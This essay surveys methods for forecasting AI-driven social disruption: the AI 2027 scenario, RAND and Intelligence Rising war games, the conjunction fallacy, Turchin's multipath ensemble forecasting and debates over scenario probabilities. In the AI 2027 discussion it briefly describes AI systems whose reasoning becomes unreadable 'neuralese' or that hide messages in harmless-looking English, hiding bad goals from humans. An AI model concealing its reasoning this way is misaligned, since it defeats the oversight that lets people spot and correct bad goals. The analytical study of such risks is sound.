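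The AI 2027 team's claims about probability mostly concerned the story's speed. Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still working on the scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept 2027, still his modal year, partly because changing the dates would have been annoying. It suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies a roughly 20% chance that AI progresses at least this quickly.

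That 20% includes every future with equally fast progress, including those where China doesn't steal a model and nobody leaks a memo, so the probability of the particular story must be far lower. In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, recalled giving "maybe 10% or 20%" to one detail, the exact goal that the AI ends up with. He added that any specific guess about this goal would be unlikely to be right.

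Critics have called *AI 2027* science fiction. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. The best evidence that the method works is a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. He anticipated chatbots, US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI that reasons step by step. But he put the export restrictions about two years too late and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that, according to Astral Codex Ten, had not happened as of April 2025. The record is impressive for 2021, but it is one scenario by one author, and people tend to remember the scenarios that came true.

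### Role-play

In a *tabletop exercise*, participants play officials, companies or whole governments. A facilitator describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator tells them what happens as a result.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the design of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercise series. Each two-hour session starts with an event that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the players work out what the event means. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions in about a year, with nine scenarios and over 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds.

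Two of the scenarios show what the players have to deal with:

- In "Robot Insurgency", they form a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president, and must recommend a government response. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on four runs.
- In "Viral Uplift", somebody accidentally releases a virus designed by AI, which causes a pandemic. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran it ten times with 119 participants, including senior officials.

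RAND's designers choose the crisis, so the exercises can't indicate how likely it is. They can show what a dozen well-informed people would try to do about it. Running the same crisis ten times also helps distinguish responses that most groups reach from those that depend on who took part.

In *Intelligence Rising*, the players create the crisis themselves. There are usually four teams, which represent governments such as the US and China and the companies that develop AI. The game's developers drew their lessons from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarises the main ones:

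- The technology companies generally end up in a race. They emphasise safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally.
- Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers' concern about this has grown over time.
- Problems such as misinformation and bias appear well before AI becomes extremely powerful.
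- Different games take wildly different paths.

I would put little weight on the first half of the first finding, because a game that divides players into rival teams and lets them develop a powerful technology will often produce a race. The gap between what companies tell governments and what they do internally is more interesting, because players seem to have arrived at it on their own. All of these findings are also impressions from people who ran the games, who may notice what they already expect.

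### What players add to a grid

Suppose four people act out the running example as a finance minister, a union leader, the head of an AI company and an opposition politician. The minister offers displaced workers generous payments if the company accepts a new tax. The company threatens to move abroad. The union leader doesn't trust either of them and calls a strike before anyone has lost a job. When the first layoffs come, the minister decides they are just a normal downturn, and payments start a year late.

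A grid would record this as strong support at the end of 2030. It would leave out the bargaining, the strike and the minister's mistake, any of which could affect whether riots break out in 2031. Players can react in ways the game's designers did not expect, whereas cross-impact scores can represent only reactions that the analysts thought of beforehand, such as layoffs that push a government to pay more.

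As with simulated experts, the share of games with a given outcome isn't the probability of that outcome. If seven out of ten games end in riots, that could be because riots are likely, because the facilitator finds them plausible, or because players who came to a workshop on AI crises expect a crisis. Players also don't lose their jobs or go hungry if they choose badly. When the teams represent governments and companies, the facilitator has to decide how millions of other people react.

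### Why detail makes a story less likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. This is the *conjunction rule*. The probability of a story with steps $A_1$ to $A_n$ is

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

where $P(A_2 \mid A_1)$ is the probability of the second step if the first has happened. With ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the result is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. A reader could find every step convincing and still be wrong to expect the story to come true. Even if each step were 95% likely, the whole story would have only a 60% chance.

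However, an outcome can be fairly likely even when a particular story leading to it is unlikely. In the running example, serious unrest after fast progress and weak support has a probability of 0.08, but serious unrest by any route has a probability of 0.151. Showing that the scenario in *AI 2027* is improbable therefore doesn't show that an AI takeover is improbable.

People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments on it in 1983. In the most famous one, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

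In an experiment closer to scenario work, at a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. Adding the invasion made the scenario less probable, but also more convincing because it supplied a reason for the break in relations.

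Critics object that some people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Wording does matter. In another of the 1983 experiments, errors fell from 65% to 25% when participants estimated numbers of people out of 100 rather than percentages. But the objection applies less to the diplomatic question, because each forecaster saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. Most readers of a published scenario likewise see only the detailed story and never have to estimate the probability of its ending alone.

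### Does a scenario stand for a family of futures?

A common reply is that nobody expects every detail to come true, and that *AI 2027* stands for a family of similar futures whose combined probability is what matters. This is reasonable, but it only works if *AI 2027* specifies which details can change before the scenario counts as wrong.

Some details of *AI 2027* could clearly be changed without affecting the rest of the story. One is the kind of contract under which the US Department of Defense hires OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they chose it to make the story concrete and were not at all confident that it was the most likely kind.

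Other details matter more, such as whether humans can read the AI's reasoning. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI stops reasoning in English and starts using "neuralese", long lists of numbers that humans can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the effect would be much the same if AIs thought in an efficient artificial language, or if training taught them to hide messages in harmless-looking English. But they accept that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that first automate AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, because humans could then spot bad goals much more easily. So the family includes any future in which humans can't follow the AI's reasoning, whatever the cause.

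This can raise the probability a lot. Suppose neuralese has a 30% probability, each of the two substitutes has 20%, and at most one of the three can happen (the numbers are invented). The broader step then has a probability of 70%, compared with 30% for neuralese alone. Dropping inessential steps also raises the probability. If only four of the ten steps in the earlier example are essential, and each is 80% likely given the essential ones before it, the family has a probability of 41%.

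The family can also be too broad to be useful. "AI improves quickly and governments struggle to keep up" is very likely, but it would hardly help anyone plan. Broad families may also overlap. And if the writers decide which details were essential only after seeing the outcome, they can count almost any outcome as a success.

The date is the hardest detail to classify. When its authors grade *AI 2027* against events, they express the real pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the story, so a delay counts as a partial miss. That seems a fair way to judge the story's account of how AI develops. But a government that had spent its emergency budget by 2027 might reasonably call the scenario wrong.

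### The missing social mechanisms

Public reaction is probably an essential detail too, but *AI 2027* covers it in much less depth than the technology. The story tracks computing power and research speed from one period to the next. The public appears mostly in brief passages: 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026, OpenBrain's net approval is −35% by July 2027, and after the October leak 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, and later puts officials on the committee that decides what to do about Agent-4. Some other narratives put society first, such as Citrini Research's memo on AI layoffs, written as if from 2028.

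Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that AI scenarios commonly have this imbalance. He mainly criticises two accounts of gradual decline. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, many smaller harms from AI build up until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Jedlička objects that in both accounts feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality because it includes confrontation between the US and China.

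He proposes branching scenarios on *social mechanisms*, recurring processes by which people and institutions shape what a technology does. The last column below applies his mechanisms to the running example.

| Mechanism | Jedlička's argument | Possible branch in the running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretation | People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true | Do laid-off workers blame AI or a recession? |
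| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | People who lose from AI organise, and so do those who depend on it | Do unions win public support for a ban, or do AI companies' employees and customers defeat it? |
| Path dependence and lock-in | Early choices become hard to reverse | Does parliament make the first support payments temporary or permanent? |
| Divergence between countries | Different institutions lead to different speeds of adoption | Do companies move office work abroad when the country restricts AI? |
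| Attachment and reactance | Some people bond with AI, while others resist it as a threat to their freedom | Do users of AI companions oppose restrictions? |

Jedlička's historical evidence is stronger support for the claim that people will resist than for the claim that resistance will change the outcome. He cites the Luddites, who broke machines in England in 1811–12, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines, but concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A scenario might therefore need to include riots without needing to change the path AI takes.

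Kulveit and colleagues also have a reason to expect little successful opposition, since they assume that governments will use AI to strengthen their security forces. Strikes may also lose much of their power if AI can do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička replies that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Office workers have far more leverage if they organise while companies still need them than if they wait until they have been replaced.

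Jedlička acknowledges that he doesn't offer a systematic procedure for building scenarios from these mechanisms. With such a procedure, the scenarios would soon multiply as they do in grids, where five questions with two answers each turn one story into 32. A more manageable approach would be to add a branch only where public reaction could stop or redirect the technology. In *AI 2027*, the obvious place is October 2027, when the leak has turned the public against OpenBrain and many legislators want to stop AI altogether. Both published endings follow from what the committee decides about Agent-4. A third could begin with Congress taking over that decision.

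## Simulating many paths: ensemble forecasting of societies

A computer can follow thousands of paths a society might take, compared with the two or three an author can follow by hand, but someone must first write rules for how the society changes from year to year. Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study political crises in history, proposed with colleagues in 2018 to forecast social breakdown and recovery in this way. They called the method *multipath forecasting* and compared it to the ensembles that meteorologists use. The share of runs that end in upheaval can look like a probability, but it depends on what the modeller put in.

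### Ensembles in weather forecasting

An *ensemble* is a set of model runs, from one model or several, whose spread expresses uncertainty. Meteorologists need ensembles because small errors in today's measurements grow. A model that starts with slightly wrong winds over the Atlantic can put next week's storm in the wrong country. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has produced ensembles since 1992, therefore runs its model about 50 times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. It also varies how the model handles processes too small to calculate directly, such as individual clouds. Some forecasters also combine models from several weather centres, since each makes different simplifications.

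If 15 of 50 runs bring a storm on Friday, a forecaster might start from a probability of 30%. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the spread of past ensembles matched their errors. Suppose an ensemble of $M$ runs has mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $s^2$, and the temperature turns out to be $y$. If reality behaves like one more run of the model, then on average over many forecasts

$$\text{mean of } (y-\bar{x})^2 = \left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right) \times \text{mean of } s^2$$

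With 50 runs, the mean squared error should be 2% larger than the mean variance. If the gap is much larger, the runs resemble each other more than they resemble reality, and the ensemble is overconfident. As a cruder check, the real temperature should fall outside the range of all 50 runs about 4% of the time (2 in 51).

Meteorologists can make these checks every day at thousands of weather stations, but forecasters of state breakdown get a few outcomes per decade to check against.

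### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose a modeller turns the running example into a year-by-year simulation of layoffs, support payments and riots. The modeller could be wrong about four things.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | How an ensemble can represent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | How many people already distrust the government? | Start runs from different values that fit the surveys |
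| Parameters | How much do 100,000 layoffs add to the chance of a riot? | Draw a new value for each run |
| Model structure | Do riots spread between cities, or do cities riot for the same reasons? | Run several models with different equations |
| Future human choices | Will the government raise its payments? | Give each choice a probability, or run the model separately for each |

Varying the parameters can change the result even if their average stays the same. For example, each radical might recruit either 0.8 or 1.4 new radicals, with equal probability. A single run with the average, 1.1, shows a growing movement. In an ensemble, the movement dies out in about half the runs and grows much faster in the others.

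Structural uncertainty is harder to represent because somebody has to think of the alternative model. *Phase Transitions of Civil Unrest across Countries and Time* (2023) gives two possible explanations for why unrest clusters geographically. In "true contagion", unrest spreads between countries through communication and social networks. In "apparent contagion", countries with similar cultures have similar grievances. Models of either kind might fit the same records but give different predictions about whether calming one country would protect its neighbours.

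Human choices differ from other sources of uncertainty because the reader of the forecast may be the one choosing. A finance minister deciding how much to support displaced workers needs one forecast that assumes strong support and another that assumes weak support. Being told there is a 38% chance that she will support them helps her little. Turchin cites both unpredictable human actions and imperfect knowledge as reasons to simulate many paths.

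### Structural-demographic theory

Multipath forecasting builds on *structural-demographic theory*, which Jack Goldstone developed to explain revolutions. In its basic version, population grows faster than employment, so wages fall and owners of land or capital get richer. More people then seek elite positions than there are positions to fill, which Peter Turchin calls *elite overproduction*. Some of those who fail become rivals of the existing elite and mobilise the discontented poor. Meanwhile, the state runs out of money and loses public trust. Youth and urbanisation add to the pressure. The *Research Framework* page on Turchin's website describes people in their twenties as especially easy to radicalise and cities as easier places to organise.

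Turchin's *Political Stress Indicator* combines these pressures by multiplication:

$$\Psi = \text{mass mobilisation} \times \text{elite mobilisation} \times \text{state fiscal distress}$$

If all three rise by half, the indicator more than triples (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). If one stays near zero, the indicator stays low however high the others go. Turchin measures mass hardship by relative wages, the median wage divided by GDP per head, so hardship by this measure can grow even while real pay rises. The indicator is not a probability, so a doubling means unrest is twice as likely only if the historical data show that relationship.

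Goldstone applied the approach to the English and French revolutions, the fall of the Ming dynasty and the European revolutions of 1848. *Squeezed from the top* finds that rises in the indicator preceded the major periods of political conflict in Chile over 80 years. These studies explain crises that had already happened. To learn how often the indicator gives a false alarm, researchers also have to count the times it rose and no crisis followed.

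### The 2018 proposal

Turchin, Witoszek and colleagues (2018), in *A History of Possible Futures*, planned to build a forecasting "engine" in three stages:

1. Study eight countries in depth: Germany, Austria, Italy, England, Poland, Ireland, Norway and the US. Each study would cover a century with a crisis in the middle, either the revolutions and civil wars of the mid-19th century or the turmoil of the 1910s to 1930s. The team wanted to explain, for example, why the stresses of the 1920s and 1930s led to fascism in Germany and Italy but not in Norway or the US.
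2. Collect data on 200 societies that faced a crisis in the past five centuries, then analyse how economic, political and cultural conditions affected the violence and the recovery.
3. Build two kinds of model. *Agent-based models* simulate individuals who react to each other, potentially millions of them. Aggregate models use equations for totals and averages, such as incomes. The simulated individuals, added together, should reproduce the aggregate trends.

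The plan gives culture an unusually large role, including *habitus*, the ingrained values and habits that affect whether people trust each other and cooperate. Habitus may matter a great deal, but it is hard to measure without hindsight. For example, a historian who knows that a country turned fascist may find fascist tendencies in its earlier literature. In a published response, *Futurology Needs to Focus on Measurable Variables, Causality and Social Structural Models*, Lempert (2018) urged the field to learn from past mistakes.

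The team would test the engine by "retrodiction", forecasting past crises that played no part in building it, and would reserve four cases from outside Europe for this. They would also use failures on historical cases to refine the models, repeating this until the high-probability paths matched what happened. These two aims can conflict, because a case stops being an independent test once the team has adjusted the model to fit it. Four cases also provide little evidence. If the engine gave each a 20% chance of collapse and none collapsed, that would hardly count against it, since four such cases would all survive 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

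Turchin and colleagues want to identify the combinations of conditions that make breakdown much more likely. They do not claim to predict the date or details of particular events.

### The prototype for the United States

In *Multipath Forecasting*, Turchin (2021) presented a prototype model. He fitted and tested it on American history of the 19th and 20th centuries, then ran it beyond 2020 under different policies.

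The prototype treats radicalism like an infectious disease. People are naive (not yet radical), radicalised, or moderate (formerly radical). Wikipedia's *Multi Path Forecasting*, an unreviewed draft and therefore a weak source, gives this formula for the risk of radicalisation in year $t$:

$$\alpha(t) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_w(w_0 - w) + \alpha_e(e - e_0) + \alpha_{20}$$

Here $w$ is the relative income of ordinary people and $w_0$ is its initial level; $e$ is the elite's share of the population and $e_0$ is its equilibrium level (for example 1%); and $\alpha_{20}$ is the effect of a large young generation. The draft gives a base risk $\alpha_0$ of 0.1 and weights of 1 for income ($\alpha_w$) and 0.5 for elites ($\alpha_e$).

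In the simplest model of this type, where $S$, $R$ and $M$ are the naive, radical and moderate shares of the population and $\rho$ is the share of radicals who turn moderate each year, the yearly update is

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - \alpha S_t R_t$$
$$R_{t+1} = R_t + \alpha S_t R_t - \rho R_t$$
$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \rho R_t$$

Radicals increase when $\alpha S$ is greater than $\rho$. Suppose that 90% of people are naive ($S = 0.9$) and 15% of radicals turn moderate each year ($\rho = 0.15$); both figures are invented. At the base risk of $\alpha = 0.1$, radicalism declines, because $\alpha S$ is 0.09. If relative income falls by 0.1, the risk doubles to 0.2 and radicalism spreads, because $\alpha S$ rises to 0.18. A modest fall in relative income can therefore cause radicalism to grow instead of decline in the simulation.

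If the draft's numbers are right, the elite term has little effect, since doubling the elite from 1% to 2% of the population adds only 0.005 to the risk. The small effect fits the draft's description of relative income as the most important driver, but it fits poorly with the theory's emphasis on elite overproduction, unless the prototype rescales the elite's share.

Turchin describes the policy experiments in his 2023 book *End Times*. If relative wages stay low, radicalism peaks in the 2020s, then subsides as disillusioned radicals become moderates. It returns about 50 years later, when a new generation has replaced those moderates. Raising relative wages comes too late to prevent the first peak but can prevent the second. These conditional forecasts compare policies without estimating how likely a government is to adopt them.

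### What the programme has produced since

The historical database now exists, though not in the form planned. A 2024 paper by Hoyer, Holder, Bennett and colleagues, listed on Peter Turchin's website, covers 168 crises from prehistoric to post-industrial times. The team recorded consequences such as civil war, epidemics, population loss and constitutional reform. They found that these consequences were uncorrelated with each other and largely unpredictable from a society's size, religion or administration, and concluded that there is no typical crisis.

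This is a problem for a programme that hoped to predict how crises turn out. It doesn't show that the programme has failed, because the properties in that comparison were not the same as the pressures in structural-demographic theory. But unless somebody finds better predictors, the simulated paths in an ensemble should spread very widely once a crisis begins.

Orlandi and Turchin (2025) apply the method to a second country in *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*. They project political stress to 2050 with and without various interventions, and plan to check their predictions in ten years. No publication on the website's list since mid-2023 describes a finished engine that links simulated individuals to national trends.

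The programme's best-known success predates multipath forecasting. In 2010, Turchin predicted in *Nature* that the US would suffer major upheaval beginning around 2020. *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem* (Chan, 2020) reports that Turchin based this on the frequency of past unrest and on trends such as falling wages and rising debt. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) later found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased in the US and several Western European countries.

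Turchin published the forecast ten years ahead, which makes it much better evidence than an explanation after the event. But he gave no probability, and "more unrest" would have had a fair chance of coming true anyway. Smartphones and a pandemic could also have contributed to the unrest. Georgescu's *The structural-demographic theory revisited* tested the theory on US data from 1948 to 2020 and found no support for its central predictions about labour supply, elites and instability. So Turchin may have been right about 2020 partly because of factors outside his theory.

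Independent tests of structural-demographic theory remain rare. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts 35 works mainly about the theory, and only these two set out to test it.

### A rival model

Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025), in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, expect governments to run short of money rather than collapse. They argue that as the population ages and its working-age share falls, governments collect less tax but must pay for more pensions and health care.

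| Country | Fall in working-age share by 2050 | Forecast for 2029–2050 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | About 15 percentage points from its 2010 peak | Fiscal crisis |
| United States | At most about 4 points | Stable, but needs the political will to pay for higher spending |
| India | About 2 points | Probably needs more tax revenue |
| Sweden | About 2 points | Stable |

The paper also projects the ratio of government revenue to spending forward in a straight line from the last three years of data, assuming no pandemic, financial crisis or major war. The resulting lines are almost flat, so the forecast of a Chinese fiscal crisis comes from the paper's reasoning about ageing rather than from the projection.

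They gave their data to Claude, an AI model, in December 2023 and thought its answer overlapped with theirs. The overlap is weaker for China, where Claude predicted that revenue would fall from 26% to 23% of GDP and spending from 35% to 31%, so revenue would still cover about 74% of spending.

The two theories disagree most about the US, where Turchin sees a political crisis and Zeng and colleagues see a gradual political shift. Both give reasons to expect trouble in China, since the number of graduates there is rising steeply. Testing the theories against each other would require a shared definition of instability, because at present a decade of angry elections and unpaid pensions could count as evidence for either. The disagreement is useful to someone building an ensemble because it shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of model, which Zeng and colleagues' single-path projection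 can't show.

### How well conflict forecasts do when tested

A model that fits past data on unrest can indicate how common very violent years are, but not which years those will be. In *A Universal Model of Global Civil Unrest* (2012), stress builds up at points on a grid, and unrest spreads between connected points. The model has two free parameters, and the average of 500 runs closely matched the distribution of yearly unrest incidents in every region of the world.

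The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force tried to identify which countries were at risk. Goldstone and colleagues published its model in 2010. They compared countries where civil war or a democratic reversal began between 1955 and 2003 with similar countries that stayed stable. The model used only four factors: the type of political regime, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. It separated unstable from stable countries two years ahead with over 80% accuracy.

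A model that is 80% accurate can still give mostly false warnings when instability is rare. Suppose that 2% of countries become unstable in a given year, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of those that do and 80% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 country-years, it flags 16 of the 20 that become unstable but also 196 of the 980 that don't. Only 16 of the 212 warnings, or 7.5%, are right. A government should still take a warning seriously, because a flagged country's risk is nearly four times the average.

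Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020) found in *The Future Is a Moving Target* that the model's predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the period its developers had used to validate it, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline, and the researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

ViEWS, an early-warning project based in Uppsala and Oslo, runs competitions in which teams forecast conflicts that haven't happened yet. In the first, they predicted monthly changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022), in *United They Stand*, report that a simple ensemble of the entries beat the average entry. This is a low bar, because for squared errors it follows from arithmetic. If $\bar{f}$ is the average of the forecasts $f_i$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

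$$(\bar{f}-y)^2 = \text{average of } (f_i-y)^2 - \text{average of } (f_i-\bar{f})^2$$

The ensemble beats the average entry by exactly the amount by which the entries disagree. Beating the best entry or a forecast of no change is harder.

A second competition required probability distributions for the number of deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, because a single best guess does not show the small chance that a conflict escalates catastrophically. Both competitions covered months, while most scenarios of AI disruption cover years or decades.

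### When the share of runs is a probability

In each simulation of the running example, the computer randomly draws the speed of AI progress, then a level of support that depends on that speed, then whether serious unrest follows. Over many runs, the share with serious unrest will approach 15.1%, the probability implied by the invented inputs.

More runs bring the result closer to 15.1%. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 runs and about 0.001 points after a billion. But if the real probability of unrest under fast progress and weak support is 20%, not the 40% assumed, the right answer is 11.1%, and even a billion runs will give a result four percentage points too high.

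If $q$ is the probability implied by the model, $p$ the correct one and $n$ the number of runs, the expected squared error of the simulated share is

$$(q-p)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

Running the simulation for longer reduces only the second term, which in this example is already just 7% of the total after 1,000 runs.

It makes sense to treat the share as a probability when three conditions hold.

Each input needs a probability distribution justified by past data or by the judgement of forecasters with a good record, but many simulations use whatever range seems reasonable to the modeller. *Multipolar Concentration* sorts 20,000 simulated futures for Japan up to 2052 into six groups. All of them came from one model of 149 factors that the author considered important. The simulation can show which assumptions lead to similar futures, but the number of runs in a group doesn't show how likely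 that group is.

The models also have to cover the real possibilities, since no run will contain a coup if no equation allows for one. One solution is to add a residual scenario in which all the models are wrong. Suppose this scenario has a probability of 20%, and a forecaster puts the chance of unrest within it at 30%. If the models put the chance of unrest at 15.1%, the overall probability becomes 0.8 × 0.151 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 18%. The 30% is still a guess, but leaving out the residual scenario would amount to assuming that the models can't all be wrong.

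Finally, the models' errors should not be correlated. Suppose each model's estimate has a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, averaging ten models reduces the typical error to 3.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 7.4 points, and even averaging infinitely many models would only reduce it to 7.1. Pooling human forecasts has the same problem.

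No simulation of AI disruption is likely to meet these conditions fully. Forecasters can still use the share of runs that produce an outcome as a starting point for judging how likely it is, as with the 15 storms in 50 runs.

### Giving some models more weight

Climate science shows how evidence can justify unequal weights. In the newest models available for the UN climate panel's 2021 report, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Roughly a fifth of the models exceeded 5°C, the top of the panel's "very likely" range. These "hot" models were hard to reconcile with observed warming and evidence about past climates, so the panel didn't simply average all the models in its main temperature projections. Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2022 that researchers who still weighted every model equally would exaggerate future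 warming.

Knutti and colleagues (2017) proposed a formula that also corrects for models that are nearly copies of each other:

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

$D_i$ measures how far model $i$ is from the observations and $S_{ij}$ how far it is from model $j$. The numerator reduces the weight of models that fit badly. The denominator makes similar models share their weight, so two identical models get half each. Researchers choose $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$, which determine how strongly poor fit and similarity reduce a model's weight.

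Societies provide far less evidence for such weights. Suppose one model gives a country a 30% chance of breakdown in the next decade, another gives 5%, and a forecaster starts by weighting them equally. After a calm decade, the first model's weight falls only from 50% to 42% (0.5 × 0.70 ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95)). Even after 50 calm years, the forecaster would be far from certain which model was better. Testing both models on many countries would help, although a wave of unrest that hits several countries at once is weaker evidence than the same number of separate crises.

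### Can past crises tell us about AI?

There is a reasonable case that they can, because AI might disrupt society through pressures that the historical models already include. If the owners of AI systems capture most of the gains, relative wages will fall. If AI does the work of junior lawyers and analysts, more graduates will compete for fewer good positions. Governments could lose income tax just as more people need support. Zeng and colleagues leave education out of their model but accept that credential inflation and automation together could put middle-class people out of work and bring about a dramatic political shift. The American data also cover industrialisation and electrification, and people who have lost their livelihoods may react similarly whatever the cause.

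However, AI could push the inputs far beyond anything in the data. Suppose that relative wages have never fallen by more than 20%, and that a fall of that size raised the chance of serious unrest from 5% to 15% (invented figures). A straight line through these two points gives a 35% chance of unrest if wages fall by 60%. A logistic curve through the same points, which multiplies the odds by the same factor for each percentage point wages fall, gives 66%. At a 10% fall, the two differ by only about one percentage point, so researchers could not tell which is right from any realistic amount of historical data.

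Weather models face this problem to a lesser degree because much of what they calculate follows from physical laws, which also hold in conditions nobody has observed. The weights in the radicalisation formula instead summarise how people behaved in the past, and AI may change that behaviour, for example by weakening strikes and strengthening security forces. The decline of the Task Force's model suggests that such relationships can shift within a couple of decades even without a shock of this size.

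AI could also disrupt societies faster than the pressures behind past crises. Population and elite numbers usually change over decades, and Chan reports Turchin's view that crises typically last five to 15 years. Fast AI progress could displace millions of office workers in two or three years, before the change showed up in any slow-moving index. Seshat's *Exploring Polycrises* describes a second phase of the crisis database that will examine whether industrial production, global trade and telecommunications have already changed how crises unfold. If they have, that would be a reason to expect AI to do so too.

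The historical record is probably a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size. It supports the running example's assumption that weak support for displaced workers makes unrest more likely. It is much less useful for estimating the chance of unrest under fast progress and weak support, which the example sets at 40% and which contributes more than half of the total risk.

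## Should scenarios be given probabilities?

The running example gives fast AI progress a probability of 0.4. Many scenario authors would refuse to assign one, and the UK's Government Office for Science gives none for its five AI scenarios. Other researchers think that scenarios without probabilities are of little use to anyone choosing between plans. Climate researchers had the same dispute in the early 2000s and raised most of the arguments that now apply to AI.

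### The case against weights

Critics of assigning probabilities to scenarios usually start with the lack of a reference class for advanced AI. Forecasters can still produce a number, but it may have very little basis. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who once put a 90% chance on human-level AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. He later called this "complete gibberish".

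Yudkowsky's mistake, though, was to be too precise. Weak evidence is a reason to spread the probability more widely, as demographers do when they publish probabilistic projections of population decades ahead. Authors who leave out probabilities rely on the same weak evidence, because they must still judge whether each scenario is likely enough to be worth writing. The critics can fairly answer that a very wide spread may not help anyone.

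Another objection is that human choices aren't random draws. Parson, Burkett and colleagues reply that it depends on whether the choice is made by the scenario's users or by someone else. They draw this distinction in *Challenges and Controversies in Scenarios for Climate Change*, a chapter of *Global-Change Scenarios*, their report for the US government's climate science programme. The finance minister, who chooses the level of support, still needs a separate forecast for each level, but a union leader can reasonably put a probability on the minister's decision, as on any other uncertain event.

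Authors who ignore this distinction can contradict themselves. Suppose a scenario set for a parliament leaves out uncontrolled AI development, on the grounds that legislators would surely regulate it first. A legislator could then cite the set as evidence that regulation is unnecessary. The distinction is harder to apply in a report for the general public, because its readers include ministers, union leaders and AI companies.

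Critics also worry that planners will ignore any scenario given a low probability. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, US agencies failed to act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. A UK government rule can have the same effect. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that the government judges less likely than once in 100,000 years.

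A small probability only justifies dropping a case if the damage would also be fairly small. Safety regulators and defence planners routinely prepare for events they consider much less than 1% likely. Estimating a probability can also show that a case belongs on the list. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, which is roughly 1 in 6,000 a year. That is well above the UK's minimum probability, so only the two-year horizon would exclude the case.

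Finally, many scenarios are too vague to have a probability. If a scenario describes "high" public opposition to AI, nobody can say exactly which futures it covers. Morgan similarly argues in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that a probability can belong to a region of possible futures, but not to a single projected line through them. Scenario writers can replace vague terms with thresholds, as the running example does, or fall back on phrases such as "more likely than". Thresholds work well for unemployment but less well for a society's loss of trust in its institutions.

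### The case for weights

Choosing between plans implies some position on likelihood, but the choice may not reveal a specific probability. If a company compares average results and refuses to pay $1 million to insure against a $50 million loss, it behaves as if the loss has less than a 2% chance of happening. Its refusal shows only that upper limit. A company that would be bankrupted by the loss might sensibly buy the insurance at a much lower probability, so buying it would not imply that the company puts the chance above 2%.

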